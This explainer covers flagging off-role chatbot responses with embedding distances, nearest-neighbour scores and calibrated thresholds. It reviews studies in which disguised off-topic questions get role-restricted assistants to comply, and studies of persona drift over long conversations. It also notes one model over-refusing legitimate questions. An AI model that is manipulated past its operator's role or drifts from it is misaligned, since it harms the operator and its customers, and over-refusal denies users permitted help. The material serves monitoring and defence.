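# Flagging off-role model responses with embedding distances and divergence scores, and setting the threshold

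## Roles, off-role responses and what a distance score measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token using probabilities they compute from all the text before it. A company that offers such a model to its customers, called the operator here, often wants something narrower than a general assistant, so it gives the model a role. A role is what the operator has told a deployed model to be and do. It covers the model's subject matter, manner, identity and limits. The operator usually sets the role through a system prompt, a set of written instructions that comes before the conversation and that the customer normally does not see. A response that breaks any part of the role is off-role.

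Models do go off-role, and an operator with thousands of conversations a day cannot read them all. One option is an LLM judge, a second language model instructed to say whether each response keeps to the role. Another, which takes less computation, is a distance score. The detector measures how far each response is from known in-role text, or how far the model's token probabilities are from some reference, and flags the responses whose score passes a cut-off. The score is easy to compute, but it is harder to establish whether it has much to do with the role, and the answer depends a good deal on which kind of breach the operator is worried about.

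### Four ways to leave a role

For example, a bank might deploy a support assistant that answers questions about accounts, cards and fees, writes briefly and politely, presents itself as the bank's automated assistant, and must not give investment advice. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) includes the system prompt for a very similar assistant, BankHelper, which may answer general questions about fees and account types but may not advise on loans, investments or retirement planning.

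Such an assistant can leave its role in four ways. It can stray from its subject matter, for example by solving a customer's fractions homework. Its manner can be wrong, as when it uses slang or gives a long lecture. It can break its identity by claiming to be a human member of staff, which BankHelper's prompt expressly rules out. It can also fail in conduct by doing something the role forbids, such as recommending an investment or asking for a PIN. A response that fails in conduct can still have the right subject matter, manner and identity, and this causes most of the later problems.

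Three responses from the bank's assistant will serve as test cases throughout.

- The fee answer. A customer asks what it costs to use a debit card abroad, and the assistant gives the percentage and says where the full list of charges is. This is in-role.
- The fund recommendation. A customer with savings in a current account asks what to do with them. The assistant suggests moving half into a global index fund, explains the fund's annual charge and offers help with opening an investment account. The text is fluent and courteous, and the advice may even be sound. It is off-role.
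- The poem refusal. A customer wants a poem for a daughter's birthday. The assistant says that it cannot write poems, sends its good wishes and asks whether there is anything to sort out with the account. This is in-role, but few of the assistant's other responses look like it.

The term "off-role" describes the response, not the request. The poem request is well outside the bank's business, but the refusal is what the operator wanted, so the response is in role. Much of the published work classifies requests as on-topic or off-topic, so its numbers need some adjustment before they apply to a detector that scores responses.

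### From text to score

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand, that represents a text. A separate model, trained to place texts used in similar ways close together, produces it. The numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Two explanations of a card fee are close to each other even if they share few words, and a cake recipe is farther away. No single coordinate stands for "gives advice" or "claims to be human". The training determines which similarities bring texts close together, and subject matter is usually a prominent one.

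To use embeddings for detection, the operator needs a reference set, which is a collection of texts treated as in-role. The detector compares new responses with this set. For the bank, it might be two thousand past answers that staff have read and approved. An operator without such answers can write anchors, which are short texts that represent wanted or unwanted behaviour, and use them in the reference set or alongside it. The detector gives each response a score, and here a higher score always means further from the role. The detector flags any response that scores above the threshold. The operator decides what happens next, such as holding the response, having a person review it or logging it.

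Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measure drift against a single reference text. They study simulated conversations in which one model plays a client with a given character. Before the conversation starts, they ask the model a probe question about that character's concerns, emotions or motivations. Some turns later they ask the same question again, embed both answers and take the distance between them as the severity of the drift. Because both answers are to the same question, a change of topic cannot explain the distance. A detector on live bank traffic lacks this control, because customers ask about different things and even the in-role answers are far apart from one another.

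A second family of scores compares probabilities instead of embeddings. At each position in the response, these scores measure how far the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens are from those of a reference, such as the same model under a different prompt. The terms "score" and "threshold" mean the same thing here as they do for embeddings.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the bank collects 1,000 responses, has staff label each one as in-role or off-role, and runs the detector at a fixed threshold. The counts below are invented for illustration.

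| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-role | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| In-role | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all responses that are off-role (here 50 of 1,000, or 5%). Recall is the share of off-role responses that the detector flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of in-role responses that it flags (95 of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged responses that are off-role (40 of 135, or about 30%).

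With nineteen in-role responses for every off-role one, a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate produces mostly false alarms, about seven in every ten flags. This is because 10% of the in-role responses is a larger number than 80% of the off-role ones. Precision falls as off-role responses become rarer, even if the detector does not change, so anyone quoting precision has to state the mix of responses they measured it on.

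All of these except prevalence depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold either lowers the false positive rate or leaves it unchanged, and the same is true of recall. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random off-role response scores higher than a random in-role one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The 1,000 responses contain 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one off-role and one in-role response, and AUROC is the share of those pairs that the score ranks correctly.

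The table alone gives only a range for that share. In 40 × 855 = 34,200 pairs (72%), the detector flagged the off-role response and passed the in-role one, so the order is certainly right. In 10 × 95 = 950 pairs (2%), it did the reverse, so the order is certainly wrong. In the remaining 26%, both responses fell on the same side of the threshold, and we would need the scores to know which was higher. The AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98, so results at a single threshold reveal rather little about the ranking. An operator also can't choose a threshold from the AUROC alone, even if it is good.

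To set the threshold, the operator needs a calibration set, which is data kept apart from fitting and used only for this purpose. If the operator reuses the reference set instead, its responses will look closer to it than new in-role responses would, and the threshold will be too low.

### The assumption, and how it fails

Flagging by distance assumes that off-role responses lie far from the reference set and in-role responses lie near it, but the definition of a role doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the reference set consists of ordinary answers about accounts and cards, and the fee answer scores 0.10, the fund recommendation 0.25 and the poem refusal 0.60 (these numbers are also invented).

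With the threshold at 0.40, the detector flags the poem refusal, which is in role, and misses the fund recommendation, the breach the bank most wants to catch. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 catches the recommendation but still flags the refusal. No threshold can flag the recommendation without also flagging the refusal, because the refusal scores higher. The recommendation scores higher than one of the two in-role responses and lower than the other, so the AUROC on this tiny sample is 0.5.

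The distance score misses the fund recommendation because it shares percentages, charges, account names and a courteous close with legitimate answers. The recommendation is off-role because it breaks a rule in the system prompt, and a rule about conduct need not correspond to any region of the embedding space. A response that explains what an index fund is, declines to recommend one and gives the phone number of the bank's licensed advisers keeps to the role, but it uses nearly the same words as the recommendation. A one-sentence claim to be human in an otherwise ordinary fee answer would probably be just as hard to detect, since the rest of the text would keep the embedding close to that of an ordinary answer.

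The false alarm has a different cause. The poem refusal is out-of-distribution, which means unlike the data a detector or model was fitted on, whether or not anything is wrong with it. A distance score directly measures unlikeness to the reference, and it measures departure from the role only to the extent that the two coincide. This error is the easier one to fix. The bank can add refusals to the reference set, and because BankHelper's prompt gives a fixed sentence for them, a single anchor would cover many. Adding more in-role texts doesn't help catch the fund recommendation, and may make it harder to catch if some of them mention funds. Anchors for unwanted behaviour, such as sample investment tips, can help there, but only with breaches somebody anticipated.

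### How often models leave their roles

Lei and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on single requests. They used system prompts to turn each of 20 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) into 21 purpose-specific assistants, such as BankHelper and a medical appointment scheduler. They asked each assistant 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from outside its domain, first directly and then in disguise, in English, Chinese and Hindi. To disguise each question, another language model rewrote it as part of the assistant's routine work. For example, a sum about improper fractions became a compliance audit in which the assistant had to classify a "mixed-number transaction".

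Three of the larger models, Llama-3.3 (70B), Qwen-3 (235B) and Gemma-3 (27B), failed to refuse on average about 12% of the off-topic questions when asked directly in English, and about 83% when the questions were disguised. Mistral (24B) refused 76% of the disguised questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. Among the closed flagship models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99% of the disguised questions and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95%, but GPT-5 refused only 63%. The researchers chose these requests for being off-topic, so the rates don't measure how common such failures are in a real bank's traffic, where most customers ask about their cards.

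One off-role response also makes the next more likely. Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, refused 99.6% of direct questions, but only 53% when it had just answered a disguised one. Off-role responses therefore tend to come in runs within a conversation, so 1,000 responses from 50 conversations hold less information than 1,000 responses from separate conversations.

The benchmark also offers evidence on the distance assumption. Lei and colleagues plotted embeddings of requests to the appointment scheduler in two dimensions. Direct off-topic questions sit well apart from the scheduler's genuine requests, while the disguised questions sit closer to the genuine ones without quite merging with them. So the rewriting that gets past the model also shrinks the distance that a detector would rely on. The evidence is only suggestive, since reducing embeddings to two dimensions distorts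 distances and the plot shows requests, not responses. Responses could well be harder to separate, because the disguised prompts ask for only the bare answer, and a reply such as "17/2" contains very little for an embedding to capture.

Role drift is a rise in off-role responses as a conversation grows longer. Most papers call it "persona drift", which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes as a progressive divergence of the model's behaviour from its assigned role. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of it in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts, and at each round they swapped in a probe question whose answer a short program could check. If the system prompt was to always reply in French, the program estimated the probability that the reply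 was in French. Averaged over 200 random pairs of prompts, adherence to the system prompt fell significantly within eight rounds, and the model under test began to take on its partner's persona.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models in much longer dialogues, of more than 100 rounds. Each model played eight fictional characters, among them the computer HAL 9000, in two kinds of dialogue, interviews about the character and ordinary tasks such as recipes and travel plans. An LLM judge rated the responses for the character's knowledge, for style and for staying in character. All three ratings fell, though less for larger models. In the task dialogues, the drop was significant by round 7 and the ratings never recovered. In the interviews, it became significant only in the last rounds.

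For detection, what the models drifted towards matters more than the size of the drop. They stayed coherent, but their responses grew steadily more like those of the same model with no character assigned. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the two had fallen by 41%. Vampires and sitcom managers sound very different from a default assistant, so when a model loses one of these characters, there is a change for a distance score to measure. A bank's assistant already sounds much like the default. If it drifts the same way, the change may show mainly in what it is willing to do, such as discussing index funds as a general assistant would.

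Newer evidence makes a gradual slide less certain. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took snapshots of one very long coding session and, at each one, asked 23 models small personal questions, such as which programming language they liked best. As a control, it asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. In 17 of the 23 models, answers after the real session were less assistant-like than those after the filler by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This measures drift from the default assistant manner, not from a role written by an operator. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since five judge models disagreed about even the direction of the average shift over a larger set of 57 sessions. The relative order of models was more consistent, and in a September 2026 extension Claude Opus 5 shifted a great deal and GPT-6 hardly at all. The *ContextEcho*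 result is hard to reconcile with *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracked models' internal activations and found that coding conversations were generally stable, with drift mostly in talk of philosophy and therapy.

Ding and colleagues found the shift already present at their earliest checkpoint, about a tenth of the way into a session, and it declined slightly after that. If a model shifts this early, the opening stretch of each conversation is a poor reference set, even though using it requires no labels or extra work. The reference would already contain the drift, so later responses that had drifted equally far would score as close to the role.

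## Cosine similarity and nearest-neighbour distance to reference texts

The simplest detector embeds a response, compares it with texts known to be in role, and flags the response if its embedding is too far from theirs. The operator has to decide which reference texts to use, how much text to embed at a time, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. These decisions take little work, but a bad one can leave the detector no better than guessing.

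### Which texts to compare with

The bank could embed its own system prompt and measure how far each response lies from it. This needs no data, but a system prompt is a list of instructions and doesn't look much like a response. It also names the things it forbids, so the embedding of a prompt that rules out investment advice may well lie closer to the fund recommendation than to the fee answer.

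Approved past responses are a better reference because they are the same kind of text as the responses the detector will score. Most importantly, the reference set should cover the full range of in-role responses. If none of the bank's two thousand approved answers deals with a lost card, the first correct answer about one will look off-role. The set should also contain refusals and both short and long answers. Staff have to read it carefully, because an off-role response in the set makes similar responses look in-role.

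An operator can also generate a reference for each question. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares each response with responses that the same model gives under a trustworthy system prompt, using the cosine similarity between embeddings. The paper uses this comparison to tune a method that edits the model's internal activations, not to flag responses. In a detector, it would control for topic, as Luo and Laban's repeated probe question does. However, the operator would have to generate two responses to each question, and the reference response may go off-role too.

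Anchors suit an operator with no approved responses, and they can also describe breaches that have not happened yet. How the operator writes them matters a lot, and most of the evidence on this comes from one system, Nautilus Compass, described below.

### Sentences, responses, turns and sessions

An embedder turns its input into a single point, whether the input is one sentence or a whole conversation. The longer the input, the less an off-role sentence affects that point.

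*Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single score per response can hide shifts in personality within it. In its example, GPT-4o plays someone who is neither an extrovert nor an introvert and writes an essay about the day. One essay describes an uneventful day of coffee, some work, a few conversations and a book. In another, the writer loves brainstorming with friends, suddenly wants to be alone, then goes out again and half regrets it. Both essays come out neutral when averaged over the whole text, but only the uneventful one is neutral when scored sentence by sentence.

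To measure this, Shin and colleagues split each response into sentences and had GPT-4o rate every sentence from 1 to 5 on the personality trait in question. They dropped sentences that carried no sign of it. Their sentence-level accuracy is the share of remaining sentences whose rating falls in the range for the assigned character. They also compute an internal consistency, where SD is the standard deviation of the sentence ratings:

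internal consistency = 1 − 2 × SD / (5 − 1)

If half the sentences are rated 1 and the other half 5, the mean is a neutral 3, but accuracy and consistency are both 0. The changeable essay scored 0 on accuracy and 0.06 on consistency, and the uneventful one scored 1 on both. Another measure compares ratings across repeated answers to the same prompt, so it isn't much use on live traffic, where each customer gets one answer.

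Across all the models and characters tested, accuracy per response and accuracy per sentence mostly agree (correlation 0.91), but the exceptions matter for detection. When GPT-4o had to be neither emotionally stable nor neurotic, its essays averaged 3.41, inside the neutral range of 2.33 to 3.67, although only 9% of the sentences were neutral.

These ratings come from a language model, not embeddings, but averaging hides an odd sentence in much the same way in both, as with the one-sentence claim to be human in an answer about fees. Some averaging methods make this worse. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) embeds longer texts sentence by sentence and averages the results, giving more weight to sentences close to the overall mean. This is sensible for judging general similarity, but it gives the least weight to the sentence a role detector most needs to catch.

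The alternative is to score each sentence separately and give the response its highest sentence score. This produces more false alarms in longer responses. If each in-role sentence has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the sentences are independent, a ten-sentence response has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%, chance of being flagged. Many sentences also carry no information about the role. "Is there anything else I can help with?" fits nearly any assistant, and Shin and colleagues found nothing to rate in about 16% of GPT-4o's sentences, even in essays meant to bring out a personality.

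Other sentences can only be judged in context. "Yes, I would do that" is harmless after a question about freezing a stolen card but off-role after a question about buying shares. Embedding the customer's message together with the response supplies that context. But it also brings the customer's topic into the score, so the refusal to write a poem would probably land even further from the role.

An embedding of a whole session is too coarse to catch a single breach. Embeddings of long texts also tend to crowd together, which leaves less distance to measure. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) tested three embedders and found that this crowding depends less on length than on how many different meanings a text mixes. It was mildest in texts that repeated the same material and worst in texts assembled at random. A session in which a customer moves from a card fee to a mortgage to a complaint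 is fairly mixed. To follow role drift, the operator can plot the scores of individual responses in order, without embedding the session.

For the bank, the highest sentence score probably works better for breaches of identity and conduct, because these can fit in a few words. A breach of manner, such as an overlong lecture, shows only in the response as a whole.

### From many comparisons to one score

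Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two embeddings. It is the cosine of the angle between the vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The detector uses 1 − cosine as its score, so a higher score means the vectors are further apart in direction.

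Several common embedders output vectors of length 1, and the operator can rescale the output of the others. For vectors of length 1, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance contains the same information as the cosine:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of √0.4, or about 0.63. The nearest reference text is the same under both measures. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared nineteen similarity measures on nineteen embedders. On the ten embedders whose vectors were well spread out, no alternative beat cosine by a useful margin.

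How the detector combines its comparisons makes more difference. Call the response x and the n reference texts r₁ to rₙ, all of length 1. The common options are:

- Average: 1 − cos(x, m), where m = (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n.
- Nearest: 1 − the highest of the cosines cos(x, r₁) to cos(x, rₙ).
- k nearest: 1 − the k-th highest of those cosines, or 1 − the mean of the k highest.

Taking the mean of all n cosines ranks responses exactly as the average rule does, because that mean equals ‖m‖ cos(x, m) and ‖m‖ is the same for every response.

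The average rule works poorly when a role has more than one topic. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, so that each text of length 1 is a direction on a circle. The bank has three reference answers about card fees, at 0°, 5° and 10°, and three about opening accounts, at 80°, 85° and 90°. The average of all six points to 45°, where the bank has no answers. Suppose also that the fee answer is at 8° and the fund recommendation, which mentions both charges and opening an account, is at 45°.

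| Response | Average | Nearest | 2nd nearest | 4th nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee answer (8°) | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| Fund recommendation (45°) | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The average rule gives the fund recommendation a perfect score and ranks the fee answer as further from the role. With k = 2, the order is right because the fee answer has two neighbours within 3°, while the recommendation's two nearest are both 35° away. With k = 4, the order is wrong again because there are only three texts on each topic, so the fee answer's fourth neighbour belongs to the other topic, 72° away.

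The average of several separate groups tends to fall between them, even with the hundreds of dimensions in real embeddings and the dozens of topics in a real bank. An average works for a narrow role, where the reference texts form one group. For a broader role, the nearest-neighbour rules are safer, provided k is smaller than the number of reference texts on the rarest topic that matters.

### The k-nearest-neighbour detector

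The standard nearest-neighbour rule comes from work on images. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, embed every reference item and scale each vector to length 1. The detector embeds and scales a new item the same way, then uses the k-th smallest of its distances to the reference vectors as the score. It flags the item if the score is above the threshold.

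The distance to the k-th neighbour roughly measures density. If it is small, k of the n reference items are close to the new item, so items like it are common in the reference set. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the groups, unlike Mahalanobis distance, which relies on fitted distributions.

Sun and colleagues also prove that their rule can match the best possible classifier working from estimated densities, but the proof assumes that outliers are spread evenly over the regions where in-distribution items are rare. Off-role responses from a bank's assistant don't fit that assumption. The same model writes them for the same customers, and the worst of them, such as the fund recommendation, are likely to be in or near regions full of in-role text, so the proof gives little assurance that the rule will catch them.

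The experiments used photographs as reference items. With CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, as the reference set, the detector caught on average about 89% of outliers at a 5% false positive rate, with an AUROC of 0.98. These outliers included house numbers, textures and scenes. When the outliers came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories, the detector caught 61% at the same false positive rate. These figures depend on an embedder that Sun and colleagues trained on the in-distribution categories, using a method that pulls the embeddings of same-category images together. With ordinary classifier training, the detector caught 71% of the easier outliers instead of 89%. A bank that uses a general-purpose text embedder has no such training for its own topics, so these figures don't predict its results.

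Scaling the vectors to length 1 was essential. Without it, the detector missed nearly all the outliers in a test on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, because in-distribution images had longer vectors, which made them look far apart from one another.

Sun and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 5,000 and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The reference sets held about 5,000, 500 and 1,000 images per category respectively, so k ranged from 1% of a category to all of it. It never exceeded the size of a category, which fits the two-dimensional example. When they kept only 1% of the ImageNet reference images, about ten per category, the best k fell to 10 and recall barely changed, going from 61.5% to 60.8%. So a modest reference set may be enough if it covers every topic. The results were also similar whether the detector used the distance to the k-th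 neighbour or the average distance to the k nearest.

For text, k also determines how many examples a kind of response needs before the detector accepts it. A single approved refusal in the reference set can bring the poem refusal close to the role with k = 1, but the bank needs about ten with k = 10. If staff missed one fund recommendation when they checked the reference set, it would let all later ones through with k = 1 but have little effect with k = 10. With two thousand approved answers and only 20 or 30 on some topics, a k between 5 and 10 seems a reasonable start, but the bank has to test it on its own responses.

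Sun and colleagues typically set the detector's threshold so that 95% of in-distribution items pass. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reuses the method but computes the distance from each reference item to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set, then sets the threshold at a percentile of those distances. An operator who copies this should exclude each item from its own neighbours. Otherwise each item counts as its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, and the threshold comes out too low. Neither procedure uses off-role examples, so neither controls how many off-role responses the detector misses.

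### Nautilus Compass

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes an anchor-based detector for coding agents, which are models that write and run code over long sessions. The detector works as a plugin for Claude Code and similar tools. It targets agents that forget the user's standing instructions, repeat mistakes the user has already pointed out, or invent past agreements.

The system scores only the user's prompts, so it can flag a request that invites bad behaviour but can't tell whether the model complied. On the bank's traffic, the same design would flag the request for a poem even though the model refused it.

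The default set has 25 positive anchors, which describe good working habits, and 35 negative ones. A positive example is "I check the deploy by curl-ing the live URL, not just systemctl status", which means testing the live site instead of trusting a status message. A negative example describes writing a secret key straight into a file because the project is small. Each anchor a has a weight w, normally 1. For a prompt q, the system picks the three positive anchors with the highest weighted cosine and computes

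positive = Σ w cos(q, a) / Σ w

It does the same with the three closest negative anchors, and then takes

drift = positive − negative

Despite the name, a higher drift value means the response is closer to the role, so its sign has to be flipped to match scores that rise with distance. Wang uses the top three of the 25 anchors because an average over all of them is too generic, while a single anchor can trigger an alert by itself.

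Subtracting the two similarities could help assess conduct. For example, a bank's positive anchor might decline to recommend a fund and refer the customer to an adviser, while its negative anchor recommends a fund. A response about funds will be close to both, so subtracting will mostly cancel the shared topic, and the difference may reflect whether the response recommends or declines. Nobody has tested this on a bank's responses, and embeddings may not separate recommending from declining well enough.

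Wang developed the system using 100 invented prompts, half in line with the positive anchors and half matching known failures, and reports results after each change.

| Version | AUROC | Accuracy at best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract maxims, average of anchors | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Anchors rewritten as concrete tasks | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Top three anchors instead of the average | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New embedder (BGE-m3) | 0.84 | 0.77 |
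| Ten examples based on test errors added | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The first anchors were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", and they did no better than guessing. Rewriting them as first-person sentences about specific actions, about as long as a typical prompt, raised the AUROC by 0.29, which is far too much to be chance. (Wang's discussion gives this gain as 0.42, but that is the total gain from all four changes.) Wang attributes the gain to grammar, but the rewrite also made the anchors longer and much more concrete, and the experiment can't separate these effects. One of Wang's baselines used a generic list of keywords for bad behaviour as its anchors, with no sentences about tasks, and still reached 0.75, which counts against the grammatical explanation.

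The later gains are less certain. With 50 prompts in each group, an AUROC of about 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, which is as large as the gain from the new embedder. A random scorer got 0.44 on the same prompts instead of the expected 0.5, which gives some idea of the noise.

The last gain comes from contaminated data. At the previous stage, the system had classified 23 of the 50 bad prompts as good. Wang rewrote ten such errors in general terms, added them to the negative anchors, and tested again on the same 100 prompts. Wang acknowledges that 0.92 therefore doesn't estimate performance on new prompts. The last figure in the table from before this step is 0.84, though Wang also made the earlier choices while looking at the same prompts.

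For a fairer test, Wang collected real prompts from Claude Code sessions, had Google's Gemini label them as aligned, deviating or neutral, and sampled equal numbers of aligned and deviating ones. The paper's abstract and the project's page on PyPI, a directory of Python software, both give an AUROC of 0.83 on this held-out set. But in the version of 12 May 2026, the section on the held-out test describes only the method, with the results to follow, and the abstract gives no sample size. The test also leaves out the neutral prompts, which a detector in use would also have to score, so even if the figure is correct, it probably somewhat overstates how well the system would work in practice.

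The system sorts prompts into three bands. A prompt counts as aligned if it scores above +0.05, and as a deviation if it scores below −0.032 or has a cosine of 0.538 or more to any single negative anchor. Everything else is neutral. Wang calibrated these cut-offs on the same 100 invented prompts. The −0.032 cut-off maximises Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. J gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false positive rate, regardless of how rare deviations are in real use.

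The good prompts clustered around +0.06 and the bad ones around −0.05, only about 0.11 apart, so many good prompts must fall short of +0.05 and count as neutral. A single close anchor is enough to trigger the 0.538 rule, which brings back the problem that averaging three anchors was supposed to solve.

In use, many false alarms came from messages that coding tools insert into the conversation, such as notices that a task has finished. The plugin scored these as if they were user prompts, and they contain technical words like "timeout" and "ephemeral" that also appear in negative anchors. Wang added a filter that skips these messages, and estimates that it removed 80% of false alarms in the developer's own sessions. A bank would have similar trouble with automatic greetings and legal notices, and should remove them before scoring.

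Replacing the cosine with a cross-encoder, a model that reads the prompt and anchor together, raised the AUROC by less than 0.001 and took 36 times as long. In another experiment, showing the alert to the model hardly changed its behaviour. Across 20 bad prompts and six models, a judge model's average rating rose from 0.83 to 0.84 out of 1. Of the four measures, only resistance to inventing past agreements showed a statistically significant change, rising from 0.80 to 0.87.

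The project also includes anchors for finance, but software engineers wrote them, and Wang advises having finance experts review them before use. If the detector scores responses, the bank should write anchors that look like responses, such as "I'd suggest moving half of your savings into an index fund", rather than rules or customer questions.

### Why a cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning

A cut-off such as 0.538 applies only to the embedder and anchors it was set with, and the same is true of round numbers. Herbster and colleagues count a sentence as repeated if its cosine similarity with an earlier sentence is above 0.8. That may work for their embedder, but 0.8 would indicate a quite different degree of similarity on another.

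Tacheny measured how much the meaning of the same cosine similarity varies between embedders. The test used six popular embedders to score 1,379 sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity, and Tacheny rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 (very similar) on one embedder and 0.189 (barely related) on another. In the table, precision is the share of pairs with a cosine above 0.8 that people also rated at 0.8 or higher.

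| Embedder | Rank correlation with people | Pairs with cosine of at least 0.8 | Precision, raw cosine | Precision after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

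An embedder can be very good at telling which of two text pairs is more alike and still give cosine values that mean little by themselves. The embedder that ranked pairs most like people did, e5-base, gave 82.6% of them a cosine above 0.8, while people rated only 24.5% at 0.8 or higher.

One reason is that embeddings cluster in a small part of the space. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two random texts would have a cosine of about 0. Kawin Ethayarajh found in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) that the internal vectors of three early language models occupied a narrow cone. In GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. For embedders made for comparing texts, Parupudi's average cosines for random pairs range from 0.016 for all-mpnet to 0.707 for multilingual-E5-large.

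Crowded embeddings can still rank texts well. In E5-large, random pairs have an average cosine of 0.70, but the differences between texts are spread over many directions, so cosine ranks them well and the operator only has to set the threshold to suit. In nine of Parupudi's nineteen embedders, most of them plain language models not trained for similarity, a few directions dominated the differences, and cosine ranked pairs poorly. Removing the ten most dominant directions raised their average rank correlation with the correct labels from 0.32 to 0.42. The other ten embedders, whose differences were better spread, averaged 0.60 without this step. A bank that takes embeddings straight from its chat model to save effort should first check whether a few directions dominate.

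Training settings also affect the range of cosines an embedder produces. Embedders are usually trained to pick a text's true match from a batch of candidates, and each cosine is divided by a number called the temperature before the comparison. If the true match's cosine is 0.05 higher than a wrong one's, the true match is rated e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely at a temperature of 0.05, and e⁵, or about 148, times as likely at 0.01. At a low temperature, small differences are therefore enough, and the cosines can stay bunched near the top of the scale. The *e5 large* documentation on Hugging Face gives this as the reason the model's cosines lie between about 0.7 and 1. In the thread *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user reported a cosine of 0.79 for the unrelated words "armadillo" and "read". The documentation for BGE, another family of embedders on Hugging Face,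 recommends choosing a threshold from the distribution of similarities on your own data.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more basic objection to cosine, based on simple linear models of the kind used to recommend films. These models learn one vector per user and one per item, and some forms of training depend only on the products of the two. For example, two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71. Multiplying the second coordinate of every item by 3 and dividing that of every user by 3 leaves all the model's predictions unchanged, but the two items become (1, 3) and (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.32. Such training therefore does not determine the cosine between items. In an extreme case, every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item.

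This result applies less directly to text embedders. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves that the ambiguity disappears if training holds the vectors to length 1, and Steck and colleagues suggest training on the cosine as a remedy. Many text embedders are trained on cosines, so their cosine values are not arbitrary in this sense, but they still depend on settings such as the temperature.

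Text length can also affect cosine similarity. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With BGE-base, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.45 at 10 words to 0.61 at 150 words. With all-mpnet, it stayed between 0.13 and 0.15. Longer comments were also closer to the average of the whole collection, and with BGE-base this closeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the logarithm of length.

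This is a problem for a detector that compares responses with an average, since a long lecture could score closer to the role than a one-line fee answer. Subtracting the average vector first, a common remedy for crowding, doesn't reliably help. With another embedder, DeBERTa, it left similarities high for very short and very long comments and low in between. Liu and Shu get better results by comparing texts only within bands of similar length. The bank can check whether in-role responses of different lengths get different scores and, if they do, use a separate reference set for each length band.

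Tacheny corrects for differences between embedders by fitting an increasing curve to human-rated pairs and using it to convert each embedder's cosines to the human scale. As the table shows, a cut-off of 0.8 on the converted scores gives a precision of 80% to 85% for all six embedders. However, the curves didn't work well on two other collections, where people had rated how related the sentences were rather than how similar, and the converted scores were too low. A bank would need ratings of its own kind of text, and those would still measure similarity rather than whether a response keeps to the role. An increasing curve also preserves the order of scores, so if a refusal to write a poem scores further from the role than the fund recommendation, it will still do so after conversion.

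## Mahalanobis distance from a fitted distribution

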